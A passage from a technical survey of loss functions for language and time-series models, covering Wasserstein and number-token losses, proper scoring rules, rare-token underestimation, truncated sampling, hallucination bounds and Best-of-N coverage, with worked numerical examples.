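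It is harder to say whether the change of loss improved the forecasts. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) ran three Chronos generations as baselines on the same 1,000 stretches of data. One step ahead, the CRPS was 29.9 for the original, 14.9 for Chronos-Bolt and 10.9 for Chronos-2. But the CRPS is in each series' own units, so series with large values dominate the average. When Roger and colleagues divided the quantile loss by the size of each series, the original had the lowest loss, at 0.073, compared with 0.096 for Chronos-Bolt and 0.077 for Chronos-2. Chronos-Bolt also reads its input in patches and forecasts many steps at once, so even a clear improvement would not have shown how much the change of loss contributed.

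A modeller can also keep the bins and use quantile loss. Roger and colleagues' own model, adapted from the language model Qwen3, assigns a probability to each of 1,024 ordered bins. They add these probabilities up into a cumulative curve, read the nine quantiles off it and apply the quantile loss to those.

### Chronos fine-tuned on Wasserstein loss

*Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss* (Chernov, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison because only the loss differs. Chernov fine-tuned a small Chronos model for 1,000 steps on each of 22 datasets the model had not seen, once with log loss and once with Wasserstein loss.

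The Wasserstein distance between two distributions, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means probability times the distance it travels. If the target is a single observed value $y$, all of the probability has to travel there, and the formula becomes very simple. For a forecast that gives probability $p_k$ to the value $x_k$, the loss is

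$$W(p, y) = \sum_k p_k \lvert x_k - y \rvert$$

Chernov measured the error of the median forecast, scaled by the typical error of a simple seasonal forecast, and also the quantile loss of the whole distribution. The last column of the table shows the median change across the datasets when Wasserstein loss replaced log loss.

| | Wasserstein better | Tied | Log loss better | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
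| Point error | 19 | 1 | 2 | 3% lower |
| Quantile loss | 4 | 0 | 18 | 11% higher |

The new loss gave better point forecasts but worse predicted distributions. The difference was clearest on a set of US economic indicators, where the point error fell from 0.615 to 0.557 while the quantile loss tripled, from 0.022 to 0.067. Chernov found that the predicted distributions there had become much narrower. This did little harm on most series, but when a forecast was well off, the true value lay far outside the predicted range.

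### Why distance to one observation is improper

Suppose a quantity will be 10, 12 or 30, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The table shows the expected Wasserstein loss and CRPS for a forecast that matches these probabilities and for three forecasts that each put all the probability on a single value.

| Forecast | Expected distance | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 7.71 | 3.855 |
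| Certain of 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Certain of 12 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Certain of 30 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

A forecaster who minimises the expected distance should claim to be certain of 12, although 12 is wrong 65% of the time. This is no quirk of the numbers. Let $q_j$ be the true probability of $x_j$, and let $c_k = \sum_j q_j \lvert x_k - x_j \rvert$ be the expected distance of a forecast that is certain of $x_k$. The expected distance of any other forecast is

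$$\sum_k p_k c_k$$

which is a weighted average of the $c_k$ and can't be lower than the smallest of them. The best forecast puts everything on the value with the smallest $c_k$, and that value is the median. Here 12 is the median, and the honest forecast's 7.71 is simply 0.4 of 5.7, 0.35 of 5.3 and 0.25 of 14.3. The linear score, which rewards the probability given to the outcome, has the same flaw for the same reason.

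The CRPS avoids this flaw because its second term subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. For the honest forecast, that average distance is also 7.71, so its score falls to 3.855. The three certain forecasts have no spread, so they get no reduction.

Chernov's results make sense because the Wasserstein loss pushes the forecast toward the median, which the point error evaluates, and discourages the spread that the quantile loss evaluates. One dataset covers sales of spare car parts, most of which sell nothing in most months, so the median is usually zero. On that dataset, the model fine-tuned on Wasserstein loss got a quantile loss of 1.000, the same score as forecasting zero at every quantile.

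(The Wasserstein distance itself is not at fault. Between the forecast and the full true distribution, it is zero only when the two agree. But training data supply one observation at a time, and the average distance to the observations is a different quantity from the distance to their distribution.)

### Numerals in text

General-purpose language models write numbers with their ordinary vocabulary. Some, such as Qwen2.5, split every number into digits. Others, such as Llama 3, have a single token for each number from 0 to 999.

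The number token loss in *Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2025) adds a distance term to log loss wherever the correct token is a number. One version of the term squares the difference between the correct value and the forecast's average value. As *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) notes, more than one forecast can minimize this version. If the answer is 4, a forecast split evenly between 0 and 8 also averages 4, so its distance term is zero. The other version is the Wasserstein loss described above. A workshop version of the paper reported a significant gain in numerical accuracy for a T5 model on mathematics problems, and Zausinger and colleagues later saw improvements in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

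Keeping log loss in the objective stops the forecast from putting all its probability on the median, but the forecast still shifts toward it. In the example with 10, 12 and 30, if the Wasserstein loss has a weight of 0.1, the best forecast gives the three values probabilities of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so 30 loses almost half of its probability. This shift matters much less in arithmetic. A sum has one correct answer, so the true distribution puts all its probability on that answer, and log loss, the Wasserstein loss and the CRPS all have their minimum at the same forecast.

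Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, soften the target instead. Their DIST2Loss builds a target distribution around the correct token $y$,

$$t_k \propto e^{-d(k, y)/\tau}$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\tau$ sets the amount of blur. It then adds a tenth of the KL divergence of the forecast from this target to the ordinary log loss. With squared distance and $\tau = 1$, a correct digit of 5 leads to a target of 0.56 on 5, 0.21 each on 4 and 6, and 0.01 each on 3 and 7. This loss isn't proper for the original outcomes either, but it errs in the other direction. It rewards a slightly blurred copy of the true distribution, in which a distant peak keeps its probability.

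DIST2Loss beat log loss on several tasks where tokens stand for quantities:

- Locating objects in images by writing out the coordinates of a box became more accurate by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points on eight test sets.
- A robot arm's success rate on the harder of two test levels rose from 46.2% to 51.5% with about 1,000 training examples, from 78.1% to 82.8% with 10,000, and from 84.6% to 86.1% with 100,000.
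- A Llama model that learned to rate chatbot answers from 21,000 examples agreed with human preferences 85.3% of the time on one benchmark, up from 75.3%, but only 88.1% on another, up from 87.3%.

The robot results fit the account of Chronos. Information about which tokens are neighbours helps a model, but it helps less as the training data grows. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that most of these numbers come from one or a few runs.

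Chung and colleagues also tested how much the distances themselves contribute, on a small task in which a Llama model had to infer a straight line from three points. The average error was 0.113 with log loss and 0.092 with the full method. It was 0.099 when they replaced the distance-based target with plain label smoothing, which gives every wrong token the same small share of the probability. Label smoothing therefore achieved two thirds of the gain without using distance. They describe the remaining gap as wide, but it is less than half of the standard deviation between runs.

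### The trouble with digits

When the tokens are single digits, distance between tokens is a poor guide to distance between numbers. Suppose the correct answer is 70:

| Answer | Distance in tens digit | Distance in units digit | Sum | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 69 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

If distance is measured by summing the absolute differences between digits, 79 is closer to 70 than 69 is, with a distance of 9 rather than 10. Weighting the tens digit by 10 and the units digit by 1 makes this worse, because 79 stays at 9 while 69 rises to 19. The tens digit of 69 makes it ten too low and the units digit makes it nine too high, so the number is off by only 1, but the sum of absolute differences adds the two errors instead of subtracting one from the other.

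Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, therefore score the whole number as well. Their loss has an earth mover's term for each digit, with more weight on leading digits, and two terms that compare the assembled number $X$ with the correct one $Y$:

$$\frac{\lvert X - Y \rvert}{\max(X, Y)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{\max(X, Y)}{\min(X, Y)}$$

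The relative error is 0.014 for 69 and 0.114 for 79, which ranks them correctly. Picking the most likely digit at each position would block the gradient, so the researchers use a smooth approximation of that choice.

The whole-number terms may still measure the error of a number other than the one the model favours. In normal training, a language model predicts each digit after the correct earlier digits. If the correct number is 70, a model that leans toward 69 puts most of its probability for the first digit on 6, but it then predicts the second digit after a 7, where it will probably favour 0. A loss that assembles the number from these predictions gets 60, which is off by 10, while 69 is off by only 1.

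Fei and colleagues compared their full loss with log loss and with the earth mover's distance alone. One model's accuracy at reading the time from pictures of clocks was 76.2% with log loss, 75.1% with the earth mover's distance and 87.4% with the full loss. Another model's accuracy was 95.1%, 95.3% and 98.3%, respectively. In arithmetic, the full loss improved on log loss by between 0 and 2.6 points across five models. The earth mover's distance alone did about as well as log loss in most tests, so accounting for distance helped little by itself. The earth mover's distance is not a proper scoring rule, but this did no obvious harm where each question had one answer.

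Other methods avoid digit distances. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* uses reinforcement learning for models that write out numbers. In *Better autoregressive regression with LLMs via regression-aware fine-tuning*, Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) mention another common approach, which adds a separate output for predicting numbers to the language model and trains it with a loss suited to numbers.

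### A proper loss for number tokens

Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, start from the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Let $r_k$ be the forecast probability of the number token $k$, minus one if $k$ is the correct token. The loss is

$$\sum_i \sum_j K_{ij}\, r_i r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-(x_i - x_j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

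With $\sigma = 2$ and a correct answer of 3, a forecast that puts all its probability on 4 has a loss of 0.24, and one that puts it all on 8 has a loss of 1.91. The loss cannot exceed 2, however far the forecast is from the answer.

Apart from a factor of 2, this is the bounded energy-type score with a Gaussian kernel from the opening comparison of scores. The expanded double sum contains products of the forecast's probabilities with one another, which reward spread just as the second term of the CRPS does. The loss is therefore strictly proper. In the example with 10, 12 and 30, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.49, while the best forecast that puts all its probability on one number has 0.78. Zuo and colleagues add a smoothness term, which penalises errors that change abruptly between neighbouring numbers. This term is also quadratic in $r$, so the combined loss stays proper.

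They added this loss to log loss and compared it with several rivals, including number token loss. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Model | Number tokens | Log loss | With number token loss | With smooth MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0 to 9 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0 to 9 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
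| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0 to 999 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0 to 999 | 55.7 | 48.1 | 57.7 |

Number token loss helped the models that write single digits and hurt the two with larger number tokens. The arithmetic test showed the same split. This is probably because distances between tokens can reach 999 in the larger vocabularies, so a few predictions that are far off can dominate the loss, which can't happen with the bounded loss. The models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

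The largest gains were in clock reading, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 46.4% to 74.3%. The same model gained less than a point on questions about charts. The loss added about 3% to the time of a training step for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Fei and colleagues' whole-number loss nearly tripled that time.

### Gains without distance

Zuo and colleagues checked whether the distances were responsible by scrambling them, using the MMD term without the smoothness term. One variant kept the kernel's shape but shuffled the numbers, so that 3 might count as a neighbour of 8. Another used a random kernel with no link to numbers.

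| Added to log loss | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.0 | 51.8 | 46.4 |
| Random kernel | 55.7 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Shuffled numbers | 56.2 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| True distances | 57.2 | 52.4 | 68.6 |

Using the true distances gave the best results on every task, which Zuo and colleagues take as evidence that the distances matter. But using shuffled numbers still gave 97% of the gain on clocks and more than half of it on GSM8K. Much of the benefit evidently comes from putting an extra loss on number tokens, regardless of which numbers that loss treats as close.

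Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, drop distance on purpose. Their digit entropy loss treats each of the ten digits as a yes-or-no question, takes the log loss of the model's answer, and weights it by the probability that the model gives that digit. Wrong digits that the model already considers unlikely therefore hardly count. Errors in whole-number places also get more weight than errors after the decimal point. The study kept everything but the loss fixed and averaged the accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

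| Model | Log loss | Number token loss | DIST2Loss | Digit entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 45.2 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 70.6 |

For the smaller Qwen model, the new loss without its place weights averaged 55.1, and adding the distance term from number token loss lowered this to 54.3. Surprisingly, the losses that penalise distance did not bring wrong answers closer to the correct ones. On GSM8K, the average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.72 with log loss, 0.78 with number token loss, 0.77 with DIST2Loss and 0.63 with digit entropy loss.

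Zheng and colleagues also measured how uncertain each model was about its digits. The average entropy was about 0.1 with log loss. It was much lower with number token loss, as expected from a loss that favours certainty, and above 1 with DIST2Loss, as expected from a loss with a blurred target. Zheng and colleagues designed their own loss to favour certainty too. This suits benchmarks with one right answer, but such benchmarks would not reveal a narrowing of the predicted distribution like the one in Chernov's forecasts.

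They argue that distance fails because digits in text often don't stand for quantities. In a date, an address or a serial number, 7 is no closer to 8 than to 2. When they mapped how Qwen2.5 7B represents the ten digits internally, 0 lay closer to 8 than to 1.

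## Rare tokens and the tail of the next-token distribution

In ordinary prose, unlike in an arithmetic problem, many different words could come next. After "She opened the drawer and took out a", a few words such as "knife" or "letter" might each have a probability of a few per cent, and thousands of others far less. These unlikely words form the tail of the next-token distribution, where log loss has an unusually strong effect because it has no upper limit.

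Training text contains misspellings, product codes, rare surnames and words from other languages, so tokens to which a model assigned almost no probability do appear. The model can avoid very large losses only by keeping some probability on every entry in the vocabulary.

When the observed token was very unlikely under the model, log loss pushes its logit up almost as hard as it can, whatever the reason the token was unlikely. A typing error can therefore get about the same push as the true date of an obscure battle. Only repetition separates the two, because the date may appear in other documents, while most typing errors do not recur.

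### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto (2020) made an early attempt to deal with this in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. They studied models that write headlines for news articles. In a sample of 300 headlines from their training data, 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A standard model's average log loss was 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on the rest. The model can reduce the larger losses only by giving probability to details it cannot infer from the article, and it then invents such details when it generates headlines.

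Kang and Hashimoto wanted a bounded objective, the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and it measures how well the best possible judge could tell the model's text from human text. It is hard to minimise directly, but log loss limits it through Pinsker's inequality:

$$\text{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}$$

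If a model matches human text except for a fraction $c$ to which it assigns zero probability, the total variation distance is only $c$, but the KL divergence is infinite and gives no useful upper bound on that distance. Removing that fraction from the data first gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{c^2 + 2c}$. For $c = 0.1$, this bound is 0.46, which is loose but finite.

Loss truncation first trains with ordinary log loss for a while, so that a high loss becomes informative. It then tracks the losses on recent examples and skips the update for any example whose loss is in the highest fraction $c$. For the headlines, $c$ is 0.6.

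Human ratings of quality, scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Kang and Hashimoto also sampled many headlines and kept one from the most probable tenth. Readers rated these headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 2.96 for ordinary samples from the log-loss model, but diversity fell to 0.12.

The method has an obvious cost. If 35% of headlines contain unsupported facts and training skips 60%, then it must also skip at least 38% of the faithful ones. A high loss shows that the model found a headline hard to predict, and unusual but accurate wording is hard to predict too. (Some later fine-tuning methods reduce the influence of unlikely tokens one at a time instead of dropping whole examples.)

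### Too much or too little?

Loss truncation assumes that log loss leaves too much probability on unwanted text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found that models trained with log loss give too little probability to some good text. The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so they made an artificial language in which they could compute it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this output and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

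The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement levelled off. For sentences in the training data, the shortfall had almost disappeared by about the fifth pass.

Every imperfect model underestimates the log probability of text from the true language on average, because the mean of the model's log probability minus the true log probability equals minus the KL divergence. It is more informative to know how the shortfall differs between rare and common sentences and where the missing probability goes. LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by damaging test sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. The model underestimated the probability of intact sentences and overestimated the probability of badly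 damaged ones.

The researchers acknowledge that an artificial language may be easier to learn than a real one. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models with people who fill in the next word of a sentence. The models gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people chose, and they spread their probability more evenly than people spread their answers. This is weaker evidence, because people asked for a next word tend to give the obvious one, while writers often don't, so even a perfect model of written text would spread its probability more evenly than those answers.

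Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the excess with a simple formula. They treat the model's forecast $p$ as a blend of the true distribution $q$ and a nearly uniform distribution $u$:

$$p = \lambda q + (1 - \lambda) u$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to 1. The uniform part is a hedge, because a model with low log loss must either work out exactly which words can't come next, which is very difficult, or leave a little probability on all of them. Hewitt and colleagues offer this as an idealisation, not as a measured fact about networks.

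Rare valid text can get too little probability while invalid text gets too much. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and in some context a model has learned that 1,000 of them are plausible and that something else comes next 1% of the time. In truth, that 1% belongs to 100 rare but valid tokens, which the model can't tell apart from the 48,900 invalid ones. The best it can do is to divide the 1% equally:

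| Tokens | True probability of each | Forecast for each | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plausible | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 99% |
| 100 rare but valid | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 | 0.002% |
| 48,900 invalid | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.998% |

The tail's total probability of 1% is exactly right, but each rare valid token gets about one five-hundredth of the probability it should, and nearly all of the 1% goes to tokens that never occur.

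This forecast has a lower expected loss under every strictly proper score than any other the model could make with the same knowledge. The scores differ in how heavily they penalise departures from it. Giving all 49,000 tail tokens zero probability would raise the expected Brier loss by about one ten-millionth but make the expected log loss infinite.

Language models give rare tokens too little probability partly because of the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, a token's many small downward updates and few large upward ones balance when its average predicted probability equals its frequency. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size. For a rare token, this estimate is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward updates more than the downward ones.

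*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) calculates how far RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, underestimates the probability of a token that appears at regular intervals. With typical settings and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token with a frequency of about one in 80,000 gets 77% of its correct probability, and one ten times rarer gets 3%. A smaller learning rate doesn't help. In simulations where tokens appeared at random, the underestimate for very rare tokens was even larger, while plain gradient descent got their probabilities nearly right. However, large models train on batches of millions of tokens, which confines the problem to much rarer tokens. At four million tokens per batch, the 77% figure would apply to a frequency of about one in 80 million.

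### Small errors in long texts

A 1% excess on invalid tokens hardly affects the score, since moving 1% of the probability away from the valid tokens adds only 0.01 to the average log loss. It matters much more when the model writes. If 1% of the probability at each step lies on bad tokens, the chance that a 500-token text avoids them all is

$$0.99^{500} = 0.007$$

so 99.3% of such texts contain at least one. With an excess of 0.1%, the figure is still 39%.

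One bad token can also spoil the text that follows it. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. When they blended it with a uniform distribution, the resulting model began a plausible medical description and then produced unrelated words. A single odd word had created a four-word history that never occurred in training, so the next word came from the uniform distribution alone. Neural networks handle unfamiliar histories better, but they too are trained on human text and then have to continue text they generated themselves.

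Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this drift by comparing two log losses of the same model. One is its average log loss on text that it generated itself, which is its entropy. The other is its average log loss on human text. For a perfect model the two are equal:

$$\text{calibration error} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\ln p(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\ln p(y)]$$

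A positive error means the generated text is too random, and such text tends to look incoherent. A negative error is associated with repetitive text. Cao and colleagues tested four model families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the generated text started near the same level and kept rising.

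Larger models had a lower log loss, but on articles and stories their entropy rose almost as fast as smaller models' did. In the newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the calibration error fell roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger had about 26% less error. In the older Llama 2 and Pythia families, size made almost no difference. For code, the exponent in the newer families was about −0.35, so a model ten times larger had about 55% less error. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families benefit from cleaner, less varied data late in training, but most developers have not published enough detail to check this.

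They explain the contrast between text and code with a toy model that goes off the rails whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. Suppose the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With $m$ training tokens, the chance of generating one of these once-seen tokens is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For the code, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, and ten times as much data would cut this chance by more than half. For the articles and stories, $\alpha$ was close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. More data hardly helps there, because a larger sample also contains more new words. The toy model's predictions roughly match the measured exponents, though three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

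### Cutting off the tail

Chatbots still produce long, coherent answers, partly because their developers use truncated sampling, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%.

Top-$p$ sampling repairs much of the damage from raw sampling. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones, the largest GPT-2 model scored 0.882 with raw sampling and 0.944 with top-$p$ sampling. The medium model's score rose from 0.373 to 0.915.

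Top-$p$ sampling can also remove words that are quite likely. After "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a 95% cut-off leaves no other Donald to write about. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a word should go only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and compared with the other options. Their eta-sampling keeps every token with a probability above

$$\min\left(\varepsilon,\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, e^{-h}\right)$$

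where $h$ is the entropy of the forecast and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0009. When only a few words are plausible, the threshold is $\varepsilon$. When ten thousand words are about equally plausible, it falls to about 0.000003. In 294 comparisons of long documents, readers preferred eta-sampling 53% of the time and top-$p$ 40%. It was also better at escaping from repetition. But top-$p$ was stricter in a list of countries and their capitals, where it allowed only the correct city.

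The 100 valid tail tokens and the 48,900 invalid ones in the earlier example all have the same forecast probability, so no threshold can separate them, and truncation removes both. Hewitt and colleagues warn that this may stop models from mentioning names and topics that are already rare. A truncated forecast has infinite log loss if the human text contains a removed token.

Cao and colleagues measured a milder version of this trade-off by lowering the temperature. That means dividing all logits by a number below 1, which favours likely tokens without removing any. This reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, had the same two effects, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

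The sacrifice is avoidable in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could correct its entropy without increasing its log loss if it could predict how random the rest of the text would become after each candidate token and adjust that token's probability accordingly. Their procedure is far from practical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

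Truncation can also take distance into account. In *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026) propose a method that chooses which tokens to keep partly by how far the removed probability lies from the remaining tokens, measured between the model's internal vectors for the tokens. On school word problems, the method beat earlier ones in 13 of 15 combinations of model and temperature. The method does not change the training loss.

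### Facts seen once

An invalid token can be grammatical but false, like a wrong date after "Her birthday is". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links such errors to facts that occur only once in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

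Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. About 20% of further statements would then concern people who aren't in the corpus. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model trained on the corpus can only guess those dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If it writes about such people as often as human authors do, about 20% of its birthday statements will be false. These errors arise on facts that the model never saw, and the share of facts seen once is used to estimate how often such facts come up.

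Let $s$ be the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $W$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With $s = 0.2$, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, this is $0.18 - \delta$, where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Let $A$ be the group of all answers to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. Then $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to this group, $p(A)$, and the group's true share, $q(A)$.

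Log loss tends to close this gap. If we multiply the probability of every answer in $A$ by a factor $r$ and rescale the total to one, the expected log loss becomes, up to a constant,

$$-q(A) \ln r + \ln\left(r\,p(A) + 1 - p(A)\right)$$

Its derivative at $r = 1$ is $p(A) - q(A)$, the same difference between forecast and truth that appears in the gradient for a single logit. As long as this difference isn't zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so a flexible model should end up with a small $\delta$. GPT-4 was indeed well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but less so after reinforcement learning.

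The theorem covers every training method, and the loss affects the result only through $\delta$. Log loss pushes $\delta$ toward zero, as would any other strictly proper score if training reached its minimum. The birthdays are missing because the data is scarce, and no score can supply them. A score that rewarded certainty would make the model settle on one date, which would still be wrong. A distance-sensitive score would give partial credit for a date in the right month.

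Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions correctly and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be a very poor model of human text, with a large $\delta$. A model trained only to imitate text produces "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in that text. Later training could make it abstain more, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so guessing always has a better expected score on them. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer, for example, −9, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

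Experiments support the link between calibration and error. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-count models on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies and repeated some examples to disturb the models' calibration. In a small T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% without changing the share of facts seen once, but accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements and early repetition cut them by only 8% to 10%, so miscalibration helps only if it moves probability toward known facts.

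Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that if a model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and true ones are rare, then giving probability to unseen statements almost always leads to errors, whether or not the model is calibrated. More data doesn't remove the errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

Too little memory can have a similar effect to too little data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes training a network with only one parameter per fact to tell facts from non-facts, using a weighted log loss. The network gave some non-facts the same high confidence as the facts, and it did this to more non-facts when the loss put more weight on facts.

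Scientific statements absent from a model's training data vary in plausibility, and some are discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) consider conjectures that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results published after the models' training cutoff. Models made more correct proposals when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once.

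## Likelihood training and repeated sampling on a graph task

A wrong answer does little harm if someone can check and discard it. A computer can run a program against tests, or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. A model can then try the same question many times, and needs only one correct answer. Bad tokens from the tail of its distribution still spoil individual samples, but each spoiled sample wastes only one attempt.

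### Many attempts at one question

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model, scores each one and returns the best. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method succeeds whenever at least one of the N answers is correct. The average success rate is Pass@N. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability $a$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1 - a)^N$$

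With $a = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. With $a$ at one in a million, the chance in 100 attempts is 0.01%. A single answer from each model would rarely reveal this difference, but it determines whether repeated sampling works.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also depends on the model's chance of generating a correct answer. Training makes the correct answers it generates more likely, so there is nothing to reinforce if it never generates one.

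### The coverage profile

In theory, how well does training on log loss prepare a model for this? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, approach the question with a measure they call the coverage profile. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of the response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ the model's. Then

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

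This is the share of true responses to which the model gives at most one Nth of their true probability. Despite the name, a high value is bad.

The condition is the same as $\ln(q/p) \ge \ln N$. KL divergence is the mean of that log ratio over true responses, while the coverage profile is how often the log ratio is at least $\ln N$. Suppose every prompt has one right answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of one half on every prompt. Model B is nearly certain of it on 95% of prompts and gives it a probability of one in a million on the rest.

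| Model | KL | Cov₁₀₀ | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 0.691 | 5% | 95% | 95% |

Model B is much better for a single attempt and A is better for a hundred, although their log losses are almost equal.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is enough for Best-of-N to work. For any reference source of answers, if the model's $\text{Cov}_M$ measured against that source is at most one half, then $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ attempts bring the model's expected reward to within $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the reference's. For $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 920 attempts.

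Low coverage error is also necessary, in the sense that some task will expose a high one. Let $S$ be the set of responses to which the model gives at most $1/2N$ of their true probability, and consider a task in which only those responses are correct. The chance of hitting $S$ in $N$ attempts is at most $N$ times $p(S)$, which is at most $q(S)/2$. Best-of-N therefore succeeds no more than half as often as a single draw from the reference. (This is the worst case. On another task, the neglected responses might all be wrong anyway.)

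### A bound that fails for long texts

A small KL divergence guarantees a small coverage profile. For any $N$ greater than $e$,

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

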